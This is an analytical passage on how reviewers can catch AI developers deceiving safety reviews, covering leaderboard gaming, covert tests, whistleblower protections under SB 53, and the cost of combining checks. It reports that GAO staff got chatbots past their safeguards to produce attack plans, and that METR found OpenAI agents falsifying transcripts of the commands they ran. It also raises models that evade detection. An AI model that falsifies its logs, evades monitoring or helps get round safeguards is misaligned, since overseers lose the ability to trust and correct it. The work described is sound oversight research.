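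Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 models on LMArena's main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and that LMArena let some developers publish only their best result. To measure how much luck could affect scores, they entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

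Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena disputed much of the study. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so their scores were consistent with equal quality. It also says that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. LMArena estimates that choosing the best of 50 entries adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in. Singh and colleagues had estimated the gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, using a simulation whose spread of scores LMArena called arbitrary.

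LMArena is probably right that the simulation exaggerated the effect. But overlapping margins don't answer the main objection, because a developer that picks its best score is exploiting this kind of luck. The margins on the identical copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10 if they were 95% intervals. The best of 27 identical entries would then score about 20 points above the average. LMArena's figure of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, as one would expect with more votes, so the two sides' evidence is closer than it looks.

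If a developer tests more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena sensibly marks the score as provisional until the model has collected 2,000 new votes after its release. These votes work like a reviewer's rerun because any luck that raised the chosen version's earlier score doesn't carry over to them. They help only if the developer releases the version it tested, which Meta didn't do with Maverick.

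### The GAO's undercover tests

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published covert tests of four popular chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how its staff went undercover in the spring and asked each chatbot for help planning an attack. All four chatbots' safeguards responded, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. But GAO's staff got past them with well-known techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO confirmed with experts and by other means that the plans were feasible. The information in them wasn't new, but the chatbots had assembled it much faster than a person would have.

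These tests are useful for detecting deception because the developers couldn't prepare for them. They don't suggest that any developer lied, and a reviewer can't work out from four plans how often the safeguards fail. To check a developer's claims about its safeguards, a reviewer could send the same harmful requests through the reviewer's interface and through ordinary accounts. Suppose the model refuses 98% of 200 requests through the reviewer's interface and 80% of 200 through ordinary accounts. The gap is about six standard errors, far too large to be chance, so the developer would have to explain why its safeguards are stricter for the reviewer.

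The developer may suspend accounts used for covert tests, as happened to GAO, and a private reviewer who runs such tests could break the terms of service or even the law. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith safety research and auditing. The reviewer can also agree on covert tests with the developer beforehand, without giving dates or account names. Someone who receives a request for a dangerous plan can't tell a reviewer from an attacker, so the agreement should name a senior person at the company who can confirm that an account is part of the review.

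### Private questions

Singh and colleagues measured how much a model can gain from training on data that resembles a test. They trained one model several times with the same budget but different amounts of data from LMArena's leaderboard. As that data's share of the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other kinds of task. LMArena objected that the result doesn't carry over to its leaderboard because an AI judge scores ArenaHard. The experiment still illustrates how training can raise a test score without making a model much better in general.

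When a reviewer uses private questions to look for such training, the warning sign in a safety test is a much better score on the public questions than on the private ones. In a test of dangerous abilities, it is the reverse. The two sets have to be about equally hard, which the reviewer can check by giving both to several models from other developers. If those models score 40% on each set and the model under review scores 15% on the public set and 42% on the private one, a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the gap.

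The developer's servers receive private questions as soon as the reviewer uses them, so the reviewer has to write new ones for each review or run the test in a sealed environment like the one in Google's trial. For the same reason, Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" driving cycles, or cycles that regulators would refresh periodically, after the Volkswagen scandal. Writing new questions can be slow and expensive, especially for tasks that take a skilled person days.

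### Models that never go on sale

Tests through ordinary accounts won't work on a model that only the developer's staff can use, because outsiders can't buy access to it, compare results with its users or collect its answers over time. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, although a model can cause harm without leaving the company.

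METR ran into a related limit with GPT-5.6 Sol. It was reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's bad behaviour and shared some incidents from internal use. But if a future model seemed better behaved, METR would worry that it had merely learned to avoid detection. METR believes an ordinary pre-release test cannot check for this, because the reviewer would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

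A reviewer with access to the building can get some of the advantages of testing through an ordinary account. The reviewer chooses the day, picks several employees at random, and goes to their desks to ask the model questions the developer hasn't seen, using the tools those employees use for work. To rig this test, the developer would have to give its staff the weaker model too, which would disrupt their work and reveal the deception to many more people. But the reviewer can test only models that those employees use and are willing to open.

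### Cases A, B and C

In case A, an exact rerun would probably clear the developer, because the 22% result was real. The reviewer has to try other prompts and tools, which takes skill and may take weeks. If the reviewer then gets 44%, the developer has to add the safeguards it promised, whether or not anybody lied. That score wouldn't prove that the developer had already seen one above 40%. The reviewer would need the logs of the earlier runs, or somebody who remembers them, to show that. A reviewer with worse tools than the developer's might get 30% and find nothing wrong.

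Testing is the best tool for case B if the stronger model is sold to the public. Suppose one comparison of the two models' answers has a 75% chance of detecting the substitution. If the results were independent, three comparisons with different prompts would raise that chance to about 98%, but would also raise the risk of a false alarm from 5% to 14%. The reviewer could then confirm the finding by running the hacking test on both models. Both steps together would cost far less than examining the developer's servers. If only staff can use the stronger model, the reviewer has to test it at their workstations.

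Rerunning tests does not help in case C. The developer could give the reviewer the right checkpoint, accurate settings and every transcript, and could also pass every undercover test, because the reviewer would be testing only the models the developer had declared.

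## Whistleblower channels

Someone who helped train the hidden model in case C can tell the reviewer about it without waiting for an interview. Otherwise, a reviewer who samples records has to be lucky or know roughly where to look. If the developer in case A ran its five tests on a machine outside the normal system, searching the scheduler won't reveal them, but about three people could tell the reviewer where the machine is.

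A whistleblower channel also reaches every employee, whereas a few random interviews can easily miss the handful who know about a deception. The company only has to send all staff the channel's address, which takes almost no effort, but the reviewer can't make anyone use it.

### What a channel needs

Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate committee that insiders need a clear point of contact and legal protection. In a safety review, insiders also need to know what the company has told the reviewer, and the reviewer must be able to test what insiders report.

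The reviewer should run the channel on its own servers and advise the developer's staff to use their personal phones, because an employer can usually read messages on the company Slack and see which websites company laptops visit. An anonymous employee should be able to come back and answer questions, for example through a mailbox that opens with a passcode, because a vague first message may be useless without follow-up.

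An employee who knows that the hacking test ran five times has no reason to complain until they learn that the company reported one run. Letting staff read the company's answers therefore helps, and METR asked Anthropic to do this with its checklist. A developer could go further and email its signed answers to all staff and contractors, along with the reviewer's address. The reviewer can then ask each interviewee whether they have seen the email.

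Testing a tip takes technical skill, a right to see records, and some care, because a pointed question can expose the person who sent the tip. If the reviewer in case A asks about four missing runs, the company will suspect the few people who knew about them. But if the reviewer has been requesting a random week of job records every few days since the review began, one more request will attract little attention.

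### When the company says there were no complaints

When METR asked in 2025 whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report or the documents behind it, Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies applied to the report. It said it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

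That answer is narrower than the question. It could be true even if an employee had complained that the report was misleading without alleging a breach of the policy, or had complained directly to a regulator. Nothing suggests that either happened at Anthropic, but a reviewer should ask whether anyone has complained, in any form, about anything the company has told the reviewer.

Even a complete "none" is weak evidence when it comes from the company. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance of a deception, that an employee would report a real one internally 30% of the time, and that a deceitful company would hide the report 80% of the time. An honest company always answers "none". After that answer, the chance of a deception is still

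(0.1 × 0.94) / (0.1 × 0.94 + 0.9) ≈ 9.5%.

If employees instead reported to the reviewer at the same rate, receiving no reports would lower the estimated probability of deception to about 7%. If employees reported 80% of real deceptions, receiving no reports would lower it to about 2%. So the reviewer learns more by making employees willing to report than by asking the company whether anyone has.

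The reviewer can also ask how many internal reports the company received last year on all subjects. If a company with thousands of employees received none, its staff may not know about the channel or may not trust it.

### Whom California's law protects

SB 53, the California law that also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, protects some employees more than others. The table combines its rules with those in the state's general whistleblowing law, following LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

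| Who | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | A suspected violation of the law, including SB 53 | A government or law enforcement agency; a manager; a colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| "Covered" employees, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A violation of SB 53's rules for developers, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a manager; a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem |
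| Contractors and outside evaluators | Nothing under these rules | Nobody |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

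Employees need reasonable cause for their belief, but not proof. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. According to the text of the law in AGORA, the developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can halt the retaliation during the case and make the developer pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

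Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The developer must update an employee who makes a report every month on its investigation. At least every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If the developer says it has received no reports, the reviewer can check by requesting the quarterly summaries with names removed and asking an independent director whether they are complete.

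LawAI warns that a company could often work out who sent an anonymous report, and that the law doesn't explicitly forbid it from trying. LawAI also objects that reports to the state carry no guarantee of confidentiality, but the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline does offer a limited one. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. The analysis mentions no such requirement after that.

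### What critics say is missing

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. Amendments in early September 2025 narrowed that coverage, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the removal of contractors among the changes. Excluding contractors is a serious gap for a safety review because, as LawAI notes, developers often use them to evaluate models and attack the models' safeguards. A contractor may be one of the few people who saw the unreported runs in case A.

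Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower scope to the San Francisco Public Press. He said that if too many people had these protections, more might use them unfairly, and that companies worried about their trade secrets. But federal laws protect contractors who report safety hazards in the aviation, car and rail industries, which also have trade secrets.

Critics also object to the high threshold for catastrophic risk. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, considers it arbitrary and hard to prove. LawAI points out that the wording seems to exclude a danger expected to kill 49 people, while New York's law covers significant harm to even one person. Under California's law, covered employees may report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, so the San Francisco Public Press overstates the law's limits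 when it says employees are protected only afterward.

The threshold matters less when an employee reports a lie. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk violates SB 53, so an employee in any job may report it to the state. The engineer in case A would need only reasonable cause to believe that the developer had misled the reviewer about a catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and wouldn't have to predict 50 deaths. An employee who reported a lie about a lesser danger might not be protected.

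### Telling a private reviewer

California law protects employees who go to the government or to certain people inside their company, but a nonprofit such as METR is neither. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

A tip sent through the protected route may never reach the reviewer. The Attorney General may pass covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but private reviewers are not among the recipients named in the law. The reports are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the Attorney General will publish an anonymized annual summary that combines reports from different companies. A reviewer could learn from it whether anyone had used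 this route, but not which companies the reports concerned.

A contract can fill part of this gap. The developer's promise not to punish interviewees or hold them to confidentiality can also cover anyone else who contacts the reviewer, including contractors. It should protect their shares as well as their jobs. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Employees might still have to sue to enforce the developer's promise, so lawyers should give them the right to do so when drafting it.

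A government reviewer such as CAISI has an advantage over a private one because SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to a "federal authority". The law doesn't define the term, but it probably includes CAISI, which is part of a federal agency. Reporting a risk to the Attorney General doesn't by itself protect an employee who also discloses it to a private reviewer such as METR. A private reviewer could give employees contact details for CAISI and the Attorney General, and explain which disclosures the law protects.

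LawAI notes that SB 53 also doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports or helping a government investigation. A developer could retaliate by ending the reviewer's access, unless the contract prevents it.

### European and federal rules

The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblowing tool in November 2025. People can report suspected breaches anonymously, in any official EU language, and use a secure inbox to answer follow-up questions. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and shareholders, along with relatives who might face retaliation in their own jobs.

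This would suit an employee in Paris who knows that the developer misled the Commission. But each EU country enforces the directive through its own law, so it may do little for an engineer with a Californian contract. It generally protects people who report to their employer or the authorities, which don't include private reviewers, and allows public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

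In the United States, no federal whistleblower law was written for AI employees. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment and warned the government. They consider it unclear whether existing law would have protected that person.

Three proposals in Congress would help, though none had become law by August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, for contractors as well as employees, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Grassley's bill lists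 regulators, law enforcement, Congress and the employee's own company as recipients, so even this bill would not protect a tip to a private reviewer.

Federal law could also weaken California's rules by overriding SB 53. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June on a House draft that would have set state AI laws aside for three years. Whether such a law reached SB 53's employee protections would depend on its wording.

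### Who exposes corporate fraud

Tips often expose other kinds of fraud. For *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its members about 1,921 cases. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and just over half of those tips came from employees. Internal audits exposed 14% and external audits 3%.

Tips would probably help a reviewer less than these figures suggest. The examiners described only discovered frauds, and if most frauds stay secret, 43% of the discovered ones could be a small share of the total. Most of the cases also involved people stealing from their employers, who welcomed tips. When a developer games a review, the managers who would normally receive the tip may be responsible for the deception.

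*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied frauds that are closer to the gaming of a safety review. It identified who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, more than the auditors (10%) or the main securities regulator (7%). Journalists and industry regulators were also important. Among the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their role.

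The study also suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% elsewhere. Healthcare companies often bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money it recovers. But other differences could also explain the gap. For example, many nurses and clerks can see a false bill, and the rules on billing are fairly clear.

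Later research has a similar problem. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that cases involving whistleblowers started sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. The whistleblowers may have supplied better evidence, but they may also have come forward mainly about the worst frauds, which would have led to harsh penalties anyway.

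A laboratory experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decide who is offered a reward. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes one in which rewards made people substantially more likely to report a manager who broke the law. The participants weren't risking their careers, though, so the experiment can't show how large a reward an AI engineer would need.

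Companies can also use pay to discourage whistleblowing without saying so. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their accounts, and that those granting more were less likely to face whistleblowers. AI developers pay their staff partly in shares for ordinary reasons, but this may have the same effect.

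### The OpenAI dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's investigation. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

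Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni, quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), said OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied this and called the stated reason a pretext. The three wrote in a joint letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

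Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting work, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department hadn't.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that they broke the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which a company would have good reason to protect.

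Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited their handling of information as the reason. OpenAI hasn't published what each person shared, who received it or which rule it broke, and METR declined to comment. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company was enforcing an ordinary rule or punishing people for being too open with a reviewer. There is also no public evidence that any of the three had told METR about a deception, so it is too early to call them whistleblowers.

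Whoever is right, employees have seen METR's main technical contact lose his job, and he says he received no written explanation. The three researchers wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI said it agreed with the researchers' recommendations and was still committed to outside evaluators.

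A contract could make a dispute like this easier to judge. It could list the subjects each contact person may discuss with the reviewer, and require the developer to tell an independent board member before dismissing a contact or anyone known to have used the channel. The board member would see the evidence and tell the reviewer whether it supported the stated reason for the dismissal. The developer could still dismiss someone who leaked its secrets.

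### Bounties, false tips and leaks

Brundage and colleagues include bounties for whistleblowers in their highest level of assurance. The closest American model is the programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases above $1 million. That formula would work poorly under SB 53, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and a whistleblower would therefore receive at most $300,000 per violation.

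An employee motivated only by money would come forward if

q × B > h × L + q × S,

where q is the chance that the reviewer confirms the tip, B is the bounty, h is the chance that the company identifies the employee, L is what the employee would then lose in future earnings, and S is the fall in the value of the employee's shares if the deception becomes public. Suppose that q is 50%, h is 30%, L is $2 million and S is $300,000. The bounty would then have to exceed $1.5 million, which is more than California's maximum penalty. Halving the chance of identification would cut the required sum to $900,000, so better confidentiality can replace a good deal of money. Some people would also report a dangerous lie for nothing.

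A fixed bounty from a fund that several developers pay into would be more practical than a share of a fine. The fund should pay only when records or tests confirm the tip. It also shouldn't pay more for a deception that lasts longer, since that would reward an employee for waiting to report it.

Incentives are harder to design for people who took part in the deception. If they can claim the full bounty, an employee might help set up a deception just to report it. But in case B, the only two people who know are both involved. Competition authorities deal with secret cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. A developer could similarly promise in advance that the first participant to tell the reviewer would keep their job but not collect a bounty. A company that intends to cheat might refuse to make that promise,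 so a refusal would be some evidence of cheating if other companies had agreed to it.

Bounties would also attract mistaken and dishonest tips. Checking 20 tips at two days each would take one person 40 working days. Asking for a checkable detail, such as a date, project name or job number, would reduce this work. A developer could also plant a false tip, wait for the reviewer to repeat it and then publicly disprove it, so the reviewer should publish nothing that rests on an anonymous tip alone.

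Developers have a legitimate worry about leaks. If an employee sends the reviewer a training recipe as evidence, poor storage alone could expose it and save a rival months of work. The channel's instructions should tell people to describe where a record is instead of copying it. The reviewer can then use its contractual right to see the record on the company's premises. This also protects employees, because they haven't taken any documents.

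### Cases A, B and C

A whistleblower channel works best when many people know the secret. The table shows the chance that at least one of them reports it if each decides independently.

| Case | People who know | If each would report 1% of the time | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| B | 2 | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| C | 40 | 33% | 87% | Over 99% |

As with interviews, shared pressure to keep quiet would make these figures too high.

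In case A, the three people who know about the other runs are either involved in the deception or would be easy to suspect if they sent a tip. The most promising source is a contractor or junior tester who ran one of the better tests, then read in the company's signed answers that there had been only one run. If that person names the machine used, the reviewer has a good chance of finding the logs.

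In case B, the engineer and the manager would have to report themselves, so they probably won't use the channel unless one of them expects leniency. Other employees might help without knowing about the substitution. If the company shows its staff the reviewer's test scores, people who use the current model every day may notice that the scores look more like those of an older version, and tell the reviewer.

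A whistleblower channel is probably the best single tool for case C. Even if only one in twenty of the 40 people would report the missing run, the reviewer would have a good chance of hearing about it, and a project name and a month would be enough to start checking chips, electricity and checkpoints. A channel can also reveal a secret run too small to show up in compute accounting. This only works if staff can read the list of declared runs, so the reviewer should insist that they can.

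## What each tool catches, what it costs and how to combine them

A reviewer who gets a tip about a missing training run still has to confirm it in the job records, and a reviewer who has only the records may never think to look for the run. Detecting most deceptions therefore takes more than one tool, but few reviewers have the resources to use all seven.

In the table, "high" means a competent reviewer would have a better than 70% chance of exposing the deception, "medium" means 30% to 70%, and "low" means below 30%. A dagger (†) marks entries that rest on published evidence, some of it from other industries. Unmarked entries are judgements.

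| Tool | Case A: unreported test runs | Case B: weaker checkpoint | Case C: hidden training run | What defeats it | Reviewer's time and money | Risk to the developer's secrets | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed assurances | Medium | Low | Medium | A signatory who lies or doesn't know the truth† | 2 to 5 days | Low | Yes† |
| Interviews | Medium | Low | High | Silence or coaching | About 10 days for ten people | Medium | Yes† |
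| Records and logs | Medium | Medium | Medium | Work done outside the normal systems | About 50 hours to read 299 job records | High | Partly† |
| Compute accounting | None | None | High with job records, low with yearly totals | A false figure for utilisation | 2 to 12 weeks | Medium | Partly† |
| Reruns | Medium with better tools, low with copied settings | Low | None | Poor tools, or a model that recognises tests† | 2 to 6 weeks, plus computing | Low | Yes† |
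| Tests of the model in use | Low | High if the model is public†, otherwise low | None | Keeping the model inside the company | A few days; under $1 per comparison† | Low | Yes† |
| Whistleblower channel | Low | Low | High | Fear, loyalty and shares† | A few days to set up, then 2 days per tip | Medium | Yes, with weak legal protection† |

The ratings for the three cases are mostly judgements because these tools have no public track record against an AI developer known to be lying. The exception is the test of a public model in case B, where researchers have caught companies serving something other than the advertised model.

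No tool scores "high" in case A, where the missing runs involved few people and little computing power. Case C is the easiest to expose because a large training run needs a lot of both.

Records can be unreliable even when the developer is honest, because the developer's own model could have altered them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its report on the Hugging Face attack, found that OpenAI's agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. The agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale.

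### What a review costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit could cost around $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an engagement at AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Automation might lower the costs, but auditors might spend more on computing as the stakes rise.

METR's October assessment gives a rough check on these figures. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff a little over eleven weeks, including about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly 140 working days. At an assumed $2,000 per reviewer per day with overheads, which is probably not far off, labour cost about $280,000. This is well below the estimate for AAL-2, but METR was studying one question rather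 than a whole company. It also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

Computing can cost more than people. For the Hugging Face investigation, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which comes to at most $36,000 at the same daily rate, not counting the analysis they did elsewhere. They also used about $400,000 of free API credits. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyze and delegated much of that work to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. A reviewer that has to pay for its own computing could spend most of an AAL-1 budget this way.

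Other industries spend comparable sums or more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every plant. It charges the owner of each operating power reactor an annual fee of about $5 million, which funds research and rule-making as well as oversight, and bills inspections separately by the hour. The largest American banks pay their financial auditors tens of millions of dollars a year. By these standards, several million a year is not extravagant for a company whose models might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its work with Accenture, which suggests either that the published estimates are far too low or that the money will pay for much more than audits.

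### What the developer pays

The developer's staff time probably costs more than the reviewer's bill. Employees have to search servers, attend interviews and explain what the logs mean, and the people who can do this are often the ones the developer can least spare. If each day of a reviewer's work takes half a day of an employee's time, a review of 320 working days also takes 160 days of staff time.

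Delaying a release can cost far more. In the earlier example, releasing a model a month early would earn the developer an extra $50 million, so a review that held up the release by a week would cost it about $12 million. This is a good reason to review the company on a fixed schedule instead of before each release. The reviewer can then take the time it needs, and the developer loses a common excuse for hurrying.

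Sharing secrets also creates a risk that the developer can't fully control. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) reports that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in March and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by accident. They failed, and METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and has since spent more on security.

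The drawback reviewers are most likely to overlook is that employees who expect an outsider to read a memo may leave out their doubts or settle the matter by phone. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what a reviewer could lose. The public version said that AI was making the company's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR, which had read both versions, used figures from the private one to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

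Comparing the two versions takes little effort, and every reviewer should do it. But the private version was informative because its writers had recorded their uncertainty. If reviewers treated every such difference as evidence of deceit, the next private version would probably match the public one. It is better to criticise the public wording, as METR did, and to rely where possible on automatic records such as scheduler logs, because their content doesn't depend on who will read them.

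### Combining checks

Suppose that three checks have detection probabilities of 30%, 40% and 50%. If they are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the deception is

1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5) = 79%.

Three mediocre checks would together make one fairly good check if they were independent, which requires that whatever defeats one leaves the others unaffected. That is rarely true of checks that all use the developer's records.

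Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer has cleaned up its records. All three checks fail if it has, and otherwise they succeed 60%, 80% and 100% of the time. Each check alone still detects the deception 30%, 40% or 50% of the time, as before. Using all three together detects it only 50% of the time, no better than the best single check, because they all fail when the records have been cleaned up.

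In this example, a fourth check of the same records would add nothing. An independent check that detects gaming only 30% of the time, such as asking the cloud provider, would raise the total chance of detection from 50% to 65%. So when choosing the next tool, a reviewer should care less about how good it is on its own than about whether someone who could defeat the existing checks could also defeat it.

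The seven tools fall into roughly four groups by this standard. Assurances and internal records depend on the developer. Interviews and whistleblower channels depend on employees, who may be under the same pressure to keep quiet. Suppliers' invoices depend on outside companies. Tests run through ordinary accounts depend on the model itself, provided the developer can't recognise the reviewer. A review that draws on three of these groups is much harder to game than one that uses several tools from one group.

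### False alarms

Combining checks also multiplies false alarms. Three independent checks that each wrongly flag 10% of honest developers will between them flag 27%.

Even one such check produces mostly false alarms if deceit is rare. Suppose that 5% of reviews involve deceit, and that a check catches 60% of it but wrongly flags 10% of honest developers. In 1,000 reviews:

| | Reviews | Flagged |
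|---|---|---|
| Developer is deceiving the reviewer | 50 | 30 |
| Developer is honest | 950 | 95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 125 |

Only 30 of the 125 flags, or 24%, are correct. That share depends heavily on how common deceit is, which nobody knows. It would be about 6% if 1% of reviews involved deceit, and 60% if 20% did.

A reviewer who published every flag as an accusation would therefore be wrong about three times in four. Treating each flag as a reason for a second check that draws on different evidence would reduce these errors. If the second check is as good as the first and independent of it, it will confirm 18 of the 30 true flags and about 10 of the 95 false ones, so about 65% of the confirmed flags will be true. However, requiring both checks means missing 32 of the 50 deceptions, compared with 20 after the first check alone.

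This suggests that reviewers should run cheap checks on many models and keep the expensive ones for the models those checks flag. A reviewer might compare the answers of ten models for a few dollars, then spend two weeks examining the server settings of the one whose answers look wrong. The follow-up should be more accurate than the first check, or reviewers will dismiss too many real cases of gaming.

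### How to divide the time

The three packages below assume a team of three for four weeks, a team of four for sixteen weeks, and a permanent team of six. The figures are in working days, and the split between tools is a matter of judgement.

| Work | A few weeks | Several months | Standing engagement, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms and signed assurances | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Interviews | 10 | 30 | 100 |
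| Records and logs | 8 | 80 | 320 |
| Compute accounting | 0 | 60 | 250 |
| Reruns with the reviewer's own tools | 20 | 60 | 250 |
| Tests of the model in use | 3 | 15 | 80 |
| Whistleblower channel | 4 | 15 | 70 |
| Following up conflicts and writing the report | 10 | 45 | 210 |
| Total | 60 | 320 | 1,320 |

At $2,000 a day, the labour would cost $120,000, $640,000 and $2.6 million a year. Adding the cost of computing, lawyers and security would probably bring all three close to the estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

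### A few weeks

A typical short review looks like the one METR (2026) describes in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1*. METR had ten business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible. It ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR signed off. The review was a preliminary look at how well the model could do AI research, and METR didn't design it to detect lying.

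To catch deliberate gaming in about the same time, a reviewer should examine a few results closely instead of accepting hundreds of scores. It could pick the two tests that matter most to the developer's safety argument, get signed statements of exactly how many times the developer ran them, and search the job records for other runs. It should interview ten people instead of one, including seven from the evaluation team.

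A third of the time goes to rerunning those two tests with the best tools the reviewer can build, which is the only dependable way to counter weak elicitation. Comparing the reviewed model with the publicly released one takes three days and covers case B for any model on sale.

This package leaves out compute accounting because in four weeks a reviewer would probably get only yearly totals, which the developer in case C could explain away. The reviewer would instead ask for a signed list of training runs, have the developer send it to all staff, and hope that somebody objects. If nobody does, the package misses case C. It also misses a weaker checkpoint when the stronger model is only used internally, and tests that the developer ran on a separate machine.

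### Several months

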